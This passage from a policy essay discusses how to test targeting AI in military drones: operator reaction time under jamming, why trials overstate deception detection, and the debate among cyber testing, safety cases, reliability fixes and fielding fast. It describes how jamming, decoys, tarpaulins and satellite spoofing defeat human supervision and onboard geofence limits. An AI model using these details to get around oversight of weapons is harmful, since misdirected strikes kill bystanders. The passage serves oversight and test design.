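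That person might have only about four seconds to recognise a mistake and get a command through. Suppose the camera described earlier, with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, is on a drone that locks on to a truck from 500 metres and dives at 30 metres per second. A jammer beside the truck cuts the radio link at 300 metres, and the video arrives 2.5 seconds late. The drone takes 6.7 seconds to cover the 200 metres between locking on and losing the link, but the operator doesn't see the lock until 2.5 seconds have passed. In the remaining 4.2 seconds, the truck in the video grows from 14 pixels long to about 19.

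In four seconds, an operator may notice that the system has drawn a box around a haystack, but is unlikely to recognize a well-made dummy, which at 19 pixels is hard to tell from a real truck however long the operator looks. If the system misses a target, the operator has nothing to react to. If the satellite position is false, the display may look entirely normal, as it did to the crew of the spoofed yacht.

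A better picture and a faster link would help the supervisor, but the best protection is information from another source, such as a second drone's view or a recent report that there are no trucks on that road.

Tests often overstate how well supervisors detect deception, because people who know a deception is coming look for it. Suppose that in a trial with many deceptions, supervisors catch 60 per cent of them and wrongly call off 20 per cent of genuine attacks. At the front, perhaps one approach in 100 involves a deception. In 1,000 approaches, the same supervisors would catch six deceptions and call off 198 genuine attacks, or 33 for each deception caught. Most crews would soon stop calling anything off. A fair test would hide a few deceptions among many ordinary missions and count both the deceptions missed and the genuine attacks called off. The Department of Defense manual requires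 testers to assess whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour.

The jamming that led armies to put the software on board also disables a stop button that works by radio. The last real human decision may therefore come before the dive, or even before launch, when someone sets the area, the time limit and what the drone does if it loses contact. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system is in service, and recommends that Congress require proof of robustness and oversight before a contract. The claim about fixed conditions seems right for the hardware, but commanders can still tighten the time limit or the permitted area afterwards, and should do so if tests show that supervisors notice very little.

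### The dispute over how to assess

Some would start the assessment of weapon AI from cyber testing, which already has trained teams and established phases. In 2026, the Pentagon added a manual for cyber tests during development (Jamison, 2026, *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual*). The National Academies consider hacking the most likely way for an attacker to reach the AI, and want traditional cyber tests to include attacks on the AI component.

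The main objection to having cyber teams test weapon AI is that they look for ways to break into a system, while an enemy can fool the AI without breaking in, for example by covering a target with a tarpaulin. Also, a software vulnerability is either open or closed, whereas a model will always make some errors, so there may be nothing to patch. Supporters can reply that the National Academies propose expanding cyber tests to include red teams that study camouflage and deception, and that few other testers have practice combining several small weaknesses into one serious attack. This approach works if the team gains people who know sensors and statistics, but without them it will probably find flaws such as unencrypted memory and miss decoys.

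Safety engineers from aviation and nuclear power would start by listing the ways a system could kill the wrong people. They would then set a tolerable rate for each and build a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Critics answer that these rates describe parts that fail by chance, while an enemy causes failures deliberately. Testing also can't confirm very low rates, such as the usual airliner target of about one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours.

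But aircraft designers arrange the system so that no single failure is catastrophic, rather than proving that figure by flying for a billion hours. The same approach helps against an enemy. A simple program outside the model could prevent the drone from attacking beyond a set area, whatever the model's output. It would stop a decoy from drawing an attack into a town outside that area, provided that the drone's position estimate is correct. If the limit relies on a satellite receiver that the enemy can spoof, the safeguard and the navigation can fail from the same cause, and a good safety case should uncover this.

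A third group would fix ordinary reliability problems first. They have a strong case, because many documented failures came from motors, cloud, snow and bad coordinates. If the attack on identification affects one in ten runs of the example mission, average success falls from 0.58 to 0.56, so a complete defence would add less than three percentage points. Better searching that raised the probability of finding the truck from 0.8 to 0.95 would add about ten.

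The objection is that the enemy decides how often to attack, and a trick that works will spread. If the attack affects more than about 36 per cent of missions, the defence becomes the better investment. If it affects all of them, the defence gains 26 points and the better search only six. The reply is that nobody can defend in advance against every trick, so armies should repair what fails now and watch for changes. That is reasonable if somebody is watching, which requires flight records that survive the crash or are transmitted before it. This reasoning also covers only lost missions, and waiting until a trick has spread is a much worse plan when the result is strikes on the wrong people.

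The last position is to field weapons quickly and learn in combat. In a January 2026 memo quoted by Basumallik and colleagues, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The case for this position is stronger than the slogan suggests. No test range has an enemy who is trying to survive, and the results of a six-month trial against last winter's jamming may be out of date before anyone reads them. Delay also leads to the deaths of soldiers who have to manage without the weapon.

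In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) warns that rapidly updating the directive's procedures could put American troops and allies at risk, and asks what would offset any shortening of testing. Combat is also a poor experiment, because records are destroyed, misses go unfilmed, and the enemy starts learning from any drone that comes down intact as soon as its owner does. Advocates of speed can answer that better recording would fix part of this, and that a flawed experiment with thousands of flights may still yield more information than a careful one with 30.

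Armies can probably rely on combat to measure hit rates. An army that launches hundreds of drones a week can find out within days whether an update helps, and go back to the old version if it doesn't. But combat is a poor way to measure strikes on the wrong target, because they are rare and irreversible. If a drone attacks the wrong thing once in 1,000 flights, an army will need about 3,000 combat flights to see three cases, and people may die in each. Armies should therefore test for these errors before fielding, on a range full of buses, sheds and decoys, even if they do the rest of the testing at the front.
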